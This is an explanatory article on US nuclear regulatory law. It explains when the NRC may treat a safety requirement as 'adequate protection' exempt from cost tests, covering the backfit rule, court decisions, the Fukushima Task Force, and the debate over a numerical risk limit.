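# When may the NRC call a safety requirement "adequate protection"?

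## What depends on calling a requirement "adequate protection"?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear reactors in the United States and sets their safety requirements. Its central legal duty is to ensure "adequate protection" of the public. The phrase comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which governs US civilian nuclear power, and refers to a level of safety that the NRC must enforce regardless of cost. The NRC may also require more than adequate protection, but to impose such a requirement on an existing reactor, its own regulations generally require it to show that the extra safety is substantial and worth the cost.

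The NRC therefore has to decide whether each new requirement for an existing plant is necessary for adequate protection. If it finds that it is, the owner must comply regardless of cost. If the requirement would only add to protection that is already adequate, it can normally be blocked because its benefits don't justify its cost. Neither Congress nor the NRC has ever set a numerical threshold for adequate protection.

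### The duty and the power to go further

The duty comes from section 182(a) of the Act, which covers the contents of licence applications. Under the official text on govinfo, a company that wants to operate a reactor must supply technical specifications and whatever else the Commission needs "to enable it to find" that operation will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public. The courts have treated that finding as a condition of the licence itself. In 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*, concluded from section 182(a) that the Commission must make a positive finding of adequate protection before it licenses a reactor to operate. The Commission was then the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress abolished in the 1974 law that created the NRC.

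The NRC's standard of proof is "reasonable assurance", a degree of confidence short of certainty. The phrase also appears in the Act, whose section on hearings, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2239*, requires a person who wants a hearing before a new plant starts up to point to a defect that would be contrary to "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". Adequate protection is the amount of safety required, and reasonable assurance is how sure the NRC must be that the plant provides it, so a regulator could be very sure that a plant meets a lax standard. In older NRC documents, "no undue risk" often appears in place of the Act's "adequate protection", and the NRC has used the two phrases interchangeably.

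In the text on OpenJurist, a free online legal library, Section 161 allows the Commission to set whatever standards it considers "necessary or desirable" to protect people's health or reduce the threat to lives and property, but does not require it to. "Desirable" is a broader term than "adequate". Another paragraph of the section covers the design, location and operation of facilities. For three decades after Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, no court settled how the two sections fitted together or what role cost should play.

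### The 1987 decision

The answer came out of a dispute about backfits. A backfit is a new or changed requirement, or a new interpretation of an old one, that the NRC imposes on a plant it has already approved. The first backfit rule, issued in 1970, allowed the regulator to order a backfit that would bring "substantial, additional protection", and it contained no cost test. By the end of the decade it had critics on both sides. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that the rule had not made the NRC consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. An NRC task force later reported that the staff's backfitting had cost consumers billions of dollars and might in some instances have made plants less safe. In 1985 the NRC issued a new rule under which the benefits of a backfit generally had to justify its costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists,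 an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the Act never lets the NRC consider cost.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) rejected that argument but struck down the rule anyway. Judge Mikva, writing for the court, held that the Act has two tiers. Under section 182(a), the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires and impose it on every plant, in both cases without regard to cost. Under section 161, the NRC may order safety measures beyond adequate protection, and may weigh cost as strictly as it likes in deciding whether to do so.

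Mikva drew the lower tier's bar on considering cost from several sources. Section 182(a) does not mention cost, although Congress had written cost-benefit analysis into other statutes as early as 1936. The Supreme Court's 1961 decision supported the same reading, though Mikva conceded that its holding was narrower. The Atomic Energy Commission had also taken this view in a 1973 licensing case, reasoning that a nuclear plant does not become safer because the public needs its power. The bar applies both to setting the level of adequate protection and to enforcing it against a particular plant, "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". Mikva added that adequate protection almost certainly does not mean zero risk, which leaves room above that level for the second tier.

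The 1985 rule failed on the first of those two acts. It exempted backfits needed to prevent undue risk, and a generous reading of that exemption might have saved the rule. But the NRC had told the court in its brief that it would apply cost-benefit analysis whenever it considered a stricter meaning of "no undue risk". Cost would then have helped determine a level of protection that the NRC was supposed to set without considering cost.

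Judge Williams agreed that the NRC should have to clarify the rule but refused to join the part of the opinion on section 182(a). Williams called that part dictum (remarks not needed to decide the case), because the NRC was not claiming any power to weigh cost under that section. Williams also thought the remarks unwise. If energy were very scarce, an expensive safety measure that would save a modest number of lives might take reactors out of use, and the economic damage might kill more people than the measure saved. A regulator with no power to consider cost would still have to impose it. The majority could answer the first objection by pointing to the NRC's brief as proof that the question was in dispute. The second is harder to dismiss, since the scenario shows that a rule against weighing cost can lead to deaths, but Williams accepted that no such situation was in prospect in 1987.

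The judges were unanimous on the upper tier, and Williams gave the most practical reason for having one. Many safety improvements are cheap if the builders know about them before construction but very expensive to add afterwards. If the NRC could never consider cost, it would have to choose between requiring such an improvement at every operating plant, perhaps closing some of them, and leaving it out of new plants where it was plainly worth the money.

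The NRC issued a revised rule in 1988. *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990), the NRC's handbook on the subject, records that the new rule made clear that cost plays no part in ensuring, defining or redefining adequate protection, and that the court upheld the rule. It is still in force, with minor amendments.

### The backfit rule, step by step

The rule is section 50.109 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, titled *Backfitting*. Paragraph (a)(1) defines a backfit as a change or addition to a plant's equipment or design, or to the procedures or organization needed to build or run it. The change or addition must result from a new or amended regulation, or from a new or changed NRC staff interpretation of the regulations. It must also come after a cut-off date, which for an operating reactor is the date of its operating licence.

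The reference to staff interpretations widens the rule a good deal. Much of what a plant must do in practice comes from documents in which the staff explain how they read broadly worded regulations. If the staff start to read an unchanged regulation more strictly, and a plant has to install equipment as a result, that is a backfit too. Allison and colleagues also listed actions that fall outside the rule:

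- requests for information, which have a separate and lighter test
- measures that the licensee (the company holding the NRC licence) is free to decline
- most relaxations of existing requirements
- requirements that Congress itself imposes by statute
- administrative matters, such as how many copies of a report to send in

Once an action counts as a backfit, paragraph (a)(2) requires a backfit analysis, a systematic and documented study of what the change would achieve and cost. Under paragraph (a)(3), the analysis must show that the backfit would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of the common defense and security, and that the direct and indirect costs for that plant are justified in view of the increase. A backfit must meet both conditions, no matter how little it costs or how much it improves safety.

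Paragraph (c) lists factors the NRC should consider where relevant. They include the change in risk to the public from an accidental release of radioactive material, the radiation exposure of plant workers, the cost of installation (including the time the plant stands idle), the possibility that extra complexity makes a plant harder to run safely, and the plant's age and design.

Paragraph (a)(4) then removes both the analysis and the test in three situations:

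- **The compliance exception, (a)(4)(i).** The change is necessary to bring the plant into line with its licence, with the NRC's rules or orders, or with the licensee's own written commitments.
- **The necessity exception, (a)(4)(ii).** The action is necessary to ensure that the plant provides adequate protection.
- **The redefinition exception, (a)(4)(iii).** The action defines or redefines what level of protection counts as adequate, a category that the NRC added in response to the 1987 decision.

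An action under any of these is still a backfit, as Allison and colleagues stressed, but the NRC has to give a different justification for it.

An exception frees the NRC from the cost test but does not by itself require the agency to act. Under paragraph (a)(5), however, the NRC "shall always require" a backfit that it determines to be necessary for adequate protection. A finding that a plant falls short of adequate protection therefore binds the NRC as well as the licensee. Paragraph (a)(5) does not mention compliance.

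Paragraph (a)(6) requires a documented evaluation instead of a backfit analysis. The evaluation must include the objectives of the change, the reasons for it and the basis for invoking the exception. The paragraph does not require an estimate of cost or a calculation of how much the change will reduce risk. If the danger requires immediate action, the NRC may act first and write the evaluation afterwards. The NRC may consider cost only under (a)(7), when it has to choose among several ways of reaching adequate protection.

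NRC staff decide whether a requirement counts as adequate protection before they reach the cost test. The NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines*, in a draft revision from March 2020, list five screening questions in order. The first three establish whether the proposal is a backfit. The fourth is whether an exception applies, considering adequate protection first and then compliance. The last is whether the backfit passes the cost-justified test.

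The NRC is now rewriting much of its rulebook under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. Its main proposal for reactors, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (July 2026), would set thresholds for NRC-initiated design changes at certain plants under two newer licensing routes, Parts 52 and 53 of its regulations. The proposal's summary of major provisions lists no change to section 50.109. As of September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final version.

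### An invented example

An example with an imaginary reactor that has 20 years left to run shows how much depends on the label. The plant, the accident and the cost are invented, and only the dollar value of radiation dose and the discount rates come from the NRC.

NRC staff propose an extra emergency cooling pump with its own power supply. It would cost the owner $30 million. The staff estimate that a severe accident with a large release would happen at this reactor twice in 100,000 years of operation without the pump, and once with it. Such an accident would expose the surrounding population to 3 million person-rem. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and person-rem are the sum of the doses everyone receives, so 1,000 people who receive one rem each add up to 1,000 person-rem.

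The pump lowers the yearly chance of the accident by 1 in 100,000. Multiplying that by 3 million person-rem gives an average of 30 person-rem averted each year, or 600 over the plant's remaining life.

The NRC converts radiation dose into money with a factor that it updates for inflation and income growth. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* page gives the current figure as $7,300 per person-rem in 2025 dollars. The NRC calculates this by multiplying the value of a statistical life, $12.6 million, by the risk of fatal cancer, which the US Environmental Protection Agency puts at 5.8 in 10,000 per person-rem. The value of a statistical life is what society will pay to prevent the death of one unknown person. The NRC also uses a low value of $4,300 and a high value of $10,700 per person-rem to test how much its conclusions depend on the factor. The Federal Register (2022) gives an earlier factor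 of $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars.

At $7,300, the averted dose is worth $219,000 a year. Benefits that arrive years from now count for less than money spent today, so the analyst discounts them. In its July 2026 proposal the NRC used rates of 3 and 7 percent. Over 20 years the pump's benefit comes to:

| Value per person-rem | No discounting | At 3 percent | At 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
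| $4,300 (low) | $2.6 million | $1.9 million | $1.4 million |
| $7,300 (best estimate) | $4.4 million | $3.3 million | $2.3 million |
| $10,700 (high) | $6.4 million | $4.8 million | $3.4 million |

No value in the table comes near the pump's $30 million cost. The owner would pay $50,000 for each person-rem averted, almost seven times the NRC's best estimate of what averting one is worth. A full analysis would also count contaminated property, cleanup and lost electricity. Those losses would have to reach about $180 billion per accident for the pump to break even at the 3 percent rate, and this example assumes they are well below that. The staff may regard halving the accident risk as a substantial increase in protection, which would satisfy the first part of the test in (a)(3), but the pump fails the second part, so the NRC cannot require it.

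Now suppose the staff conclude that the same plant does not provide adequate protection without the pump. At the Environmental Protection Agency's rate of 5.8 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem, the accident would cause about 1,700 deaths, and the staff judge a chance of two in 100,000 a year to be too high. They write an evaluation that records the purpose of the pump, the reasons for it and the basis for using the necessity exception. They no longer need a backfit analysis. Under (a)(5) the NRC must order the backfit, even if it would cost $300 million. The owner may propose another way to reach the same level of protection but cannot object that the level is too expensive.

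The pump, its price and the risk it removes are the same in both versions. The only difference is whether the NRC judges that the plant was already safe enough, and the rule gives no figure that outsiders could use to check that judgement. Critics have therefore suspected the NRC of skewing it in either direction.

One charge is that when a requirement would fail the cost test, the NRC calls it "adequate protection" so that it can impose the requirement without justifying the expense. The opposite charge is that the NRC withholds the label from measures that are necessary for adequate protection, to spare reactor owners the cost.

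## What does the power to redefine adequate protection add?

The necessity and redefinition exceptions both free the NRC from the cost test, but they require different findings. To use the necessity exception, the NRC has to find that a plant falls short of adequate protection, perhaps because its designers underestimated a hazard. The redefinition exception applies when the NRC changes what counts as adequate because it now believes a plant ought to be safer, even if the plant is exactly as safe as the NRC always thought.

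The extra pump for the previous section's imaginary reactor would cut the chance of a severe accident from two in 100,000 a year to one in 100,000. Suppose the NRC regards the lower figure as adequate (in reality it has no such figure). If it believed the reactor met that level until a new flood study doubled the estimate, the reactor now falls short, and the NRC can order the pump under the necessity exception. Suppose instead that the NRC had always put the risk at two in 100,000 and had accepted it. If the Commission now decides that this risk is too high, it can order the pump only by redefining adequate protection.

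A redefinition also affects more plants than a finding about flood risk, which applies to one plant and perhaps a few others like it. The NRC must impose adequate protection on every plant, so a new level applies to all of them. The NRC can choose whether to raise the level, but once it does, it must order whatever backfits are necessary to reach it.

### The gap in the 1985 rule

The 1985 rule had no redefinition exception. Its nearest equivalent covered only an "immediately effective regulatory action" needed to ensure that a plant posed no undue risk. Under a footnote, the staff still had to analyse less urgent measures that served the same purpose, but could consider cost only when choosing among acceptable solutions. Judging by the text alone, cost seemed to play no part in basic safety.

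The Commission gave a different impression in its explanatory notice, which Allison and colleagues reprint. It expected to use the exception after significant new information, or an event, had clearly shown that a plant could not stay safe without the change. It did not intend the exception to cover "new or modified interpretations of what constitutes no undue risk". In such a case, it wrote, "the rule applies", and the rule included the cost test. So the NRC apparently had to weigh cost when it considered raising the required level of protection, though it could ignore cost when a plant fell below that level.

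The Commission adopted the rule by three votes to two. James Asselstine, one of the dissenters, pointed out that the passage on new interpretations, read literally, would make the NRC show that a weaker requirement substantially increased safety. NRC staff were then working to relax the requirements for emergency core cooling and evacuation planning, which in his view also meant reinterpreting "no undue risk". He concluded that the Commission was either wasting its staff's time or planning to apply the rule only to stricter requirements. The NRC has since taken the second approach, since most relaxations now fall outside the backfit rule. It therefore needs an exception to raise the level of protection without a cost test, but usually needs none to relax a requirement.

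The 1987 court called the rule "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness" and suspected that the Commission had made it vague on purpose.

### The 1988 rewrite

The Commission did not appeal, because it thought the court's view of cost matched its own. It proposed a revised rule about five weeks after the decision and issued the final version on 6 June 1988. The revised rule no longer required action under the necessity exception to be immediately effective, and it added the redefinition exception.

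In a footnote to the 1988 notice, the Commission explained that it could redefine adequate protection without writing a general definition of the term. It would only have to judge that compliance with the rules still provided the level of protection "that had been thought of as adequate", but that this level was no longer good enough.

Thirty organizations and individuals commented. Several industry commenters feared that the two adequate-protection exceptions would "swallow" the rule. The Nuclear Utility Backfitting and Reform Group, which represented reactor owners, wanted to delete the necessity exception. It argued that the compliance exception made the necessity exception redundant, and said it had found no case in which the Commission had held that existing requirements were not enough. Two other commenters wanted to delete the redefinition exception instead. The most common request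 was that the NRC be allowed to use whichever exception survived only after significant new information or an event had clearly shown the need.

The Commission kept both the necessity exception and the redefinition exception. It presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations is adequately safe. Significant new information, or evidence that the regulations overlook an important safety issue, can overturn that presumption, and the NRC then needs the necessity exception to act. The Commission defended the redefinition exception on the ground that the court had barred the NRC from considering cost when it sets the level of adequate protection. Without the exception, readers of the rule might conclude that the NRC could not change the level, or that cost limited its power to do so. The Commission refused to make redefinition depend on significant new information.

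The Commission told those who feared that the exception would leave the rule with little effect that it expected redefinitions to be "rare". It also expected that deciding case by case, with written reasons, would protect licensees and the public from arbitrary decisions. It agreed with the industry group that any redefinition would need a reasoned analysis that openly changed the earlier standard. The D.C. Circuit upheld the revised rule in 1989.

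In 1985 the Commission said that new interpretations of either compliance or undue risk would have to pass the cost test. The 1988 rule reversed this position only for undue risk, and in 1990 Allison and colleagues still cited the 1985 position on compliance. The NRC can therefore adopt a stricter view of adequate protection without a cost test, but a stricter reading of an existing regulation does not in itself qualify for the compliance exception.

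When a commenter complained that the rule did not explain when the NRC would decide that a new level of protection was needed, Allison and colleagues also replied that no specific criteria existed. Elsewhere they described adequate protection as an evolving standard, which they expected to change with new information and improvements in nuclear technology.

The reference to technology could make the power much broader. New information may show that a plant is more dangerous than anyone realized, but better technology shows only that it could be safer. If that were reason enough to raise the level of adequate protection, the NRC could require an improvement, whatever it cost, because somebody had invented it. Allison and colleagues gave a more modest example. The NRC had proposed to amend its rule on pressurized thermal shock, which happens when cold water enters a hot reactor vessel under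 pressure and may crack steel that radiation has made brittle. New knowledge about the embrittlement had shown that the rule needed adjusting to maintain adequate protection. That sounds more like the necessity exception, since the aim was to keep the existing level.

### Uses before Fukushima

Redefinitions were rare for at least two decades, as the Commission had predicted. *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011), an NRC task force's review after the accident, found that the NRC had frequently equated adequate protection with protection against the accidents and natural hazards that a plant was designed to withstand. The NRC typically treated new requirements for more severe events, known as beyond-design-basis events, as safety enhancements, which had to pass the cost test.

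After the attacks of 11 September 2001, however, the Commission imposed new security requirements on the basis of adequate protection, including a stricter description of the attackers a plant must be able to repel. Miller and colleagues stressed that new insight into what an attack might look like had prompted the change, not an immediate or imminent threat to a plant. They cited this as a precedent for what they wanted to do about natural disasters.

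The security requirements the NRC imposed after the 2001 attacks are not a conclusive precedent for redefinition. If the NRC learned in 2001 that attackers were more capable than it had assumed, then plants were less secure than it had believed, and the necessity exception could also have covered the new requirements. They do show that the Commission was willing to raise requirements across the whole industry, without a cost test, before anyone had attacked an American plant.

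### The Fukushima Task Force

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan. About 40 minutes later a tsunami hit the plant, roughly 8 metres higher than its defences could handle. Five of the six reactors lost all alternating-current power. The three reactors that had been running eventually lost cooling, and their fuel was damaged.

The NRC asked six of its senior staff to work out what the accident meant for American reactors. Their report, dated 12 July 2011, found that a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States and that continued operation posed no imminent risk to the public. But it criticized the NRC's rules as a "patchwork" that the agency had built up over decades. Some requirements dealt with the events that plants were designed for, while separate rules covered certain beyond-design-basis events, such as the loss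 of all alternating-current power. Other measures, including guidelines for managing a severe accident, existed only as voluntary industry initiatives. Neither licensees nor NRC inspectors gave all of these measures the same attention.

Recommendation 1 was to replace the patchwork with a "logical, systematic, and coherent regulatory framework for adequate protection". The Task Force wanted the NRC to gather the scattered rules on severe events into a category of "extended design-basis" requirements with their own quality standards. Voluntary initiatives could help licensees meet requirements but should not replace them. The change would need a policy statement from the Commission, new rules and revised guidance for the staff.

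To justify its recommendations, the Task Force turned to the power to redefine. Its argument relied on defence in depth, the practice of providing several layers of protection in case one of them fails. The report concentrated on three layers:

- protecting a plant from outside events that could damage its fuel
- limiting the damage and the release of radioactive material if that protection fails
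- preparing emergency plans for the surrounding population

Miller and colleagues reasoned that adequate protection requires each of the three layers to be complete and effective, and Fukushima had shown how an extreme event could challenge all of them. They concluded that measures to complete the layers belonged to adequate protection, even though the NRC had usually treated such measures as optional extras. The NRC's press release likewise described the report's 12 recommendations as a way to redefine what level of protection is adequate.

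The Task Force came close to admitting a weakness in this argument when it wrote that defence in depth is "not, however, susceptible to a rigid definition because it is a philosophy". If adequate protection requires every layer to be complete, and nobody can define when a layer is complete, the new standard is as open to judgement as the old one. The staff would know what to look at, but not when to stop adding requirements.

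The report's two main messages were also hard to reconcile. Scientific American's *NRC Revisits Old Question* noted that the Task Force had found no imminent risk but had made a dozen major recommendations, which left the commissioners to decide when a plant is safe enough. One commissioner wrote in the voting record (NRC (2011)) that the Task Force had found the status quo "no longer acceptable", a harsher reading of the report. The power to redefine adequate protection makes the two messages compatible, because the NRC can say that plants met the old standard and that it has since decided to set a higher one. Under the necessity exception, it would have had to say that plants were already falling short.

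Some people doubted that the NRC knew enough to act. Two weeks after the report came out, *Is the NRC on target with its call to redefine nuclear safety?* (2011), a post on the American Nuclear Society's blog, ANS Nuclear Cafe, asked nuclear professionals about it. The post pointed out that the Task Force was calling for sweeping change while conceding that information about the accident was "unavailable, unreliable, or ambiguous". The Task Force said it had confined itself to matters clearly connected to the accident, such as long power failures, and that these mattered for American plants whatever the remaining details turned out to be. That is a reasonable defence of its specific proposals on flooding and backup power, but a weaker one of Recommendation 1, which would have changed how the NRC regulates severe events in general.

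The Commission set Recommendation 1 aside for longer study and addressed several of the more urgent proposals through orders to licensees in March 2012. By the end of 2013, the NRC staff had reduced Recommendation 1 to a few improvements, most importantly a formal category for requirements on beyond-design-basis events. In May 2014, the Commission rejected that category and closed the recommendation. The NRC kept adding requirements for severe events, but without the general framework the Task Force had wanted.

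In July 2026, the NRC proposed reviving part of the idea. It would add "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to the main definitions in its reactor regulations, with draft guidance on thresholds for sorting events between them. The Task Force wanted stronger defences against unlikely disasters, but the NRC is now responding to a presidential order to concentrate on "credible, realistic risks".

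### Is the exception circular?

Critics can object that the redefinition exception has no condition that the NRC could fail to meet. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the cost test does not apply if an action "involves defining or redefining" the adequate level. Suppose the staff propose a measure that costs far more than its safety benefit is worth. They cannot impose it as an improvement. But if the Commission announces that adequate protection now includes the measure, that announcement is enough to exempt it from the cost test. The NRC must give written reasons, but the rule does not specify what counts as a good reason.

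The usual reply is that the NRC must be able to change the level of adequate protection as knowledge grows. The NRC's predecessor developed the design-basis approach about half a century before Fukushima, and regulators used it to license most of today's reactors in the 1960s and 1970s. If the level were fixed, the NRC would be stuck with what those regulators considered tolerable. And if the NRC could raise the level only when the benefits justified the cost, cost would determine the level, which the 1987 decision forbids.

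This reply shows that the NRC needs some way to raise the level, but the necessity exception already deals with most new knowledge. When the NRC discovers an unforeseen hazard, or finds that a known one is much more likely than it thought, it can conclude that a plant falls short of the existing level. The redefinition exception adds the power to act when the facts about the plant are the same but the Commission has become less willing to accept the risk, or when better technology has raised its expectations. A regulator may have good reasons to act in either case, but these are also the cases in which an outsider would find it hardest to tell a real change of standard from an attempt to avoid the cost test.

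It can be hard to tell which exception applies. Without a figure for the existing level of adequate protection, nobody can show whether Fukushima revealed that American plants were below that level or persuaded the NRC that the level was too low. The Task Force chose the second description. But in 1988 the Commission included unforeseen hazards and insufficient safety margins among its examples of when to use the necessity exception, and those would have fit Fukushima quite well.

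In 1987 the industry proposed requiring significant new information before a redefinition. That would have made the exception less circular, but it would also have left little difference between the two exceptions and stopped the NRC from raising the level for any other reason. A milder remedy would be to make the NRC estimate how much a redefinition would improve public safety, still without considering cost. The footnote in the 1985 rule had required something similar for less urgent measures.

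In 1987, several industry commenters asked for the written evaluation to cover the relevant factors from the full backfit analysis. The Commission agreed that most of these factors, including the change in public risk, were appropriate in adequate-protection cases. But it declined to require them because it thought a statement of objectives and reasons would cover them where they mattered. The NRC can therefore redefine adequate protection without formally estimating the benefits or comparing them with the costs.

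The NRC's history suggests this is a real loss. Miller and colleagues recalled that some measures the NRC adopted after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident never went through a structured review. The agency later found that they brought no substantial safety benefit and removed them.

The objection is right about the wording of the rule, but the industry's fear that the exception would become the norm has not come true. The NRC usually applied the cost test to its requirements for beyond-design-basis events, and the Commission rejected the broadest redefinition its staff proposed. But the commissioners chose that restraint, and the rule's text would not prevent a future Commission from using the power more freely.

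### Certified designs

The NRC has accepted tighter limits for some reactors. It can certify a standard reactor design in advance, so that companies can build it at different sites without reopening questions the NRC has already settled. Section 52.63 of the NRC's regulations then replaces the backfit rule for the certified parts of the design. The NRC calls this protection for settled questions "issue finality", and its 2020 draft guidelines treat it as the counterpart of the limits on backfitting.

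In 1990, Allison and colleagues reported that the NRC could backfit a certified design only for the sake of compliance or adequate protection. Section 52.63 now allows the NRC to change the certified information if it finds, in a rulemaking, that the change does at least one of seven things:

- brings the design or the plants that use it into compliance with the regulations in force at the time of certification
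- is necessary for adequate protection
- reduces unnecessary regulatory burden while maintaining protection
- supplies detailed design information that inspectors will need to verify
- corrects material errors in the certified information
- substantially increases safety, reliability or security at a justified cost
- contributes to standardization

Only one of these grounds uses the words "adequate protection", and there is no separate ground for redefining it. The lack of a separate ground probably matters less than it appears to. If the NRC raised the level of adequate protection for all reactors, it could argue that adequate protection now required a change to a certified design. But it would have to make that argument in a rulemaking about the design, and could not rely on the redefinition alone.

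The July 2026 proposal would delete standardization from the list and keep the other six grounds, including adequate protection. It responds to the presidential order's call for "stringent thresholds" before the NRC can require design changes once construction is under way. If the NRC adopts the proposal, it could still require design changes that it considers necessary for adequate protection, whatever the cost to the builder.

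## Why has adequate protection never been given a number?

The NRC has never said how much risk is compatible with adequate protection, though it uses numbers for many other purposes. It limits the annual radiation dose that a plant may give a member of the public, puts a dollar value on averted dose, and since 1986 has had numerical goals for the risk that reactors pose to people living nearby. If it had set a risk limit for adequate protection, the staff could compare the imaginary reactor's estimated risk with that limit and say whether the extra pump was necessary for adequate protection or an improvement beyond it.

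The limit would not have to be zero, as the 1987 court recognized. The NRC's objection is to fixing it in advance.

### The case for judgement

The Commission defended its position in the notice accompanying the 1988 backfit rule, writing that a generally applicable definition of adequate protection "cannot exist, at least not yet" (quoted in Mikva, 1989, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). It preferred to decide case by case, using expert judgement and all the relevant information. American reactors differ in design, age and location, so a weakness that hardly matters at one plant may be serious at another with fewer backup systems or more people nearby.

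The NRC staff seldom have to decide what adequate protection means. The Commission explained that the first, and very often the only, question about a proposed backfit is whether the plant complies with NRC requirements and the licensee's own commitments. If it does not, the NRC can use the compliance exception. If it does, the NRC presumes that the plant provides adequate protection "as a minimum". The Act's broad phrase therefore gets most of its meaning from detailed rules on matters such as emergency cooling and backup power.

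A plant that complies with every NRC rule is presumed to provide adequate protection, but a plant that breaks a rule may still be adequately safe, because some rules require more than adequate protection. An outsider can't reliably sort the rules into these two tiers to find the dividing line. In the NRC's *Staff Discussion of Subpart B* (2020), the staff acknowledged that the agency had not always justified its requirements since the 1980s in terms of the two tiers. Complying with every rule also doesn't tell an owner how far the plant exceeds adequate protection.

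The NRC's other reason for caution is that risk estimates are uncertain. Engineers estimate the risk from a reactor with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they identify the combinations of equipment failures, human errors and outside events that could cause an accident, and estimate how often each might happen. Some inputs, such as how often a common type of pump fails to start, come from long experience, but others, such as the frequency of an earthquake larger than any on record, depend heavily on judgement. For rare accidents, the range of plausible estimates often spans a factor of ten or more.

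Suppose the NRC set the limit at 1.5 accidents in 100,000 years, midway between the imaginary reactor's risk with the extra pump and its risk without it. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten would not reliably show whether the reactor met the limit. An assessment can also leave out the event that causes an accident. A study of Fukushima Dai-ichi that assumed no tsunami higher than the plant's defences could have produced a reassuringly low risk estimate. Regulators insist on defence in depth partly because they expect some of their estimates to be wrong.

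A number would also have unusual legal force because of the NRC's duty under paragraph (a)(5) of the backfit rule. If adequate protection were defined by a frequency limit, a revised earthquake study could put several plants over the limit at once, and the NRC would have to order expensive changes at all of them based on that calculation. The owner of a plant just under the limit would have an equally strong argument against doing anything more.

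### The case for a number

The most obvious benefit of a numerical limit would be predictability. A company that buys or builds a reactor cannot tell how much the NRC may later require of it in the name of adequate protection, and it cannot object to those requirements because of their cost. A published limit would not remove that risk, since the NRC could change it, but the NRC would have to do so openly. The NRC itself listed "regulatory stability, predictability, and clarity" among the aims of Part 53, its new rules for licensing reactors of any technology, when it proposed them in *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*.

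A number would also help the NRC treat plants equally. Without one, it could require one plant to install a pump as a necessity but treat the same pump as an optional improvement at another plant with the same estimated risk. When the NRC decides case by case, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether such a difference has a good engineering reason or arose because the second owner objected more strongly to the price.

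The same comparison would guard against both kinds of abuse that critics suspect. The staff would have to explain why they called a measure necessary at a plant whose estimated risk was a tenth of the limit, or why they left alone a plant at ten times the limit.

Supporters of a number have a good reply to the argument from uncertainty, because the NRC already relies on these estimates when it applies the cost test. The pump failed that test because of an estimated accident frequency. If the estimate is good enough to block the pump, the NRC needs to explain why it is too poor to help decide whether the pump is necessary. The NRC could answer that the stakes are different, since a mistake in the cost test leads to one bad investment or one missed improvement, while a mistake about adequate protection could close a sound plant or keep a dangerous one running. That difference is a reason to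 use a limit carefully, but it doesn't justify having no limit.

A number would not end the arguments, because many of them would become arguments about how to calculate the risk. An owner whose plant was slightly over the limit would have an incentive to look for assumptions that lowered the estimate. But assumptions in a written risk assessment are easier to challenge than an unexplained judgement, and regulators have worked with numerical floors in parts of air pollution and food law.

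The NRC could also take a middle course between the two sides by publishing a risk figure and requiring the staff to give reasons for finding a plant above it adequate or a plant well below it inadequate. The final decision would still be a matter of judgement, but outsiders would have something to compare that judgement with.

### The 1989 decision

The Union of Concerned Scientists asked the D.C. Circuit to make the NRC adopt a fixed standard for adequate protection. The 1988 rule barred the NRC from considering cost when deciding whether adequate protection required a backfit, but the group argued that nothing in the rule would stop the agency from doing so anyway. The group wanted "objective criteria" to separate the safety measures that the NRC must order regardless of cost from those whose cost it could consider.

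Cost could influence the judgment without being mentioned. Officials who judge whether a measure is necessary usually have some idea of what it will cost. Suppose they regard the imaginary reactor as a borderline case. If the pump cost $30,000, they might readily call it necessary. If it cost $30 million, they might decide that the plant was already safe enough, and the pump would then fail the cost test. They would only have to write that existing protection was adequate. Nobody could show that cost had decided the matter by checking the plant against a numerical standard, because there isn't one.

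Mikva, who had also written the 1987 opinion, rejected the claim. That opinion had told the NRC to write a rule that followed the Atomic Energy Act. The Act does not define adequate protection, so the NRC had not disobeyed the court by leaving the term undefined.

Mikva also thought the NRC's existing regulations limited its discretion. They served as "background" standards because the compliance exception let the NRC enforce them without considering cost. When new information overcame the presumption that a compliant plant was adequately safe, the other two exceptions required the NRC to assess a backfit's safety significance before considering its cost.

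Mikva relied on *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* to support deciding case by case. In that 1947 decision, the Supreme Court allowed agencies to deal individually with problems too specialized or varied for a general rule. The group had made this argument harder to rebut by conceding in its brief that adequate protection was "an evolving standard".

The form of the lawsuit also mattered, because it was a facial challenge, which attacks the text of a rule rather than a particular use of it. The group cited two recent NRC decisions as evidence that the agency was already misapplying the rule. Mikva replied that the decisions were at most evidence that the NRC might misapply it in future, and left the group free to challenge individual decisions.

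The group also complained that the cost test was biased. The rule listed many costs, including the NRC's own staff resources, but left out some benefits, such as the large benefit of avoiding an accident. Mikva accepted that description but found the list lawful, because the NRC could consider any other relevant information and the listed "change in the risk to the public" covered most of what the group wanted.

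The decision established that the NRC may lawfully leave adequate protection undefined, but its reasoning is less persuasive as an argument that the NRC should. A standard can evolve and still have a value at any given time, as the NRC's dollar value for a person-rem does. The Commission had also objected that no definition could "guard against every possible misuse of the phrase", but few legal definitions could do that. And existing regulations are least helpful when the label matters most, which is when the NRC is considering something they do not require.

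The freedom to challenge individual decisions does not fully solve the problem either, because a challenger would have to show that cost had influenced a judgement for which the NRC need not give a figure. The group had described this same difficulty.

### The safety goals

The NRC did publish figures for how safe reactors should be. In August 1986, during the litigation over the first cost-test rule, the Commission set two general goals in a policy statement. People living near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. The risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that from other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

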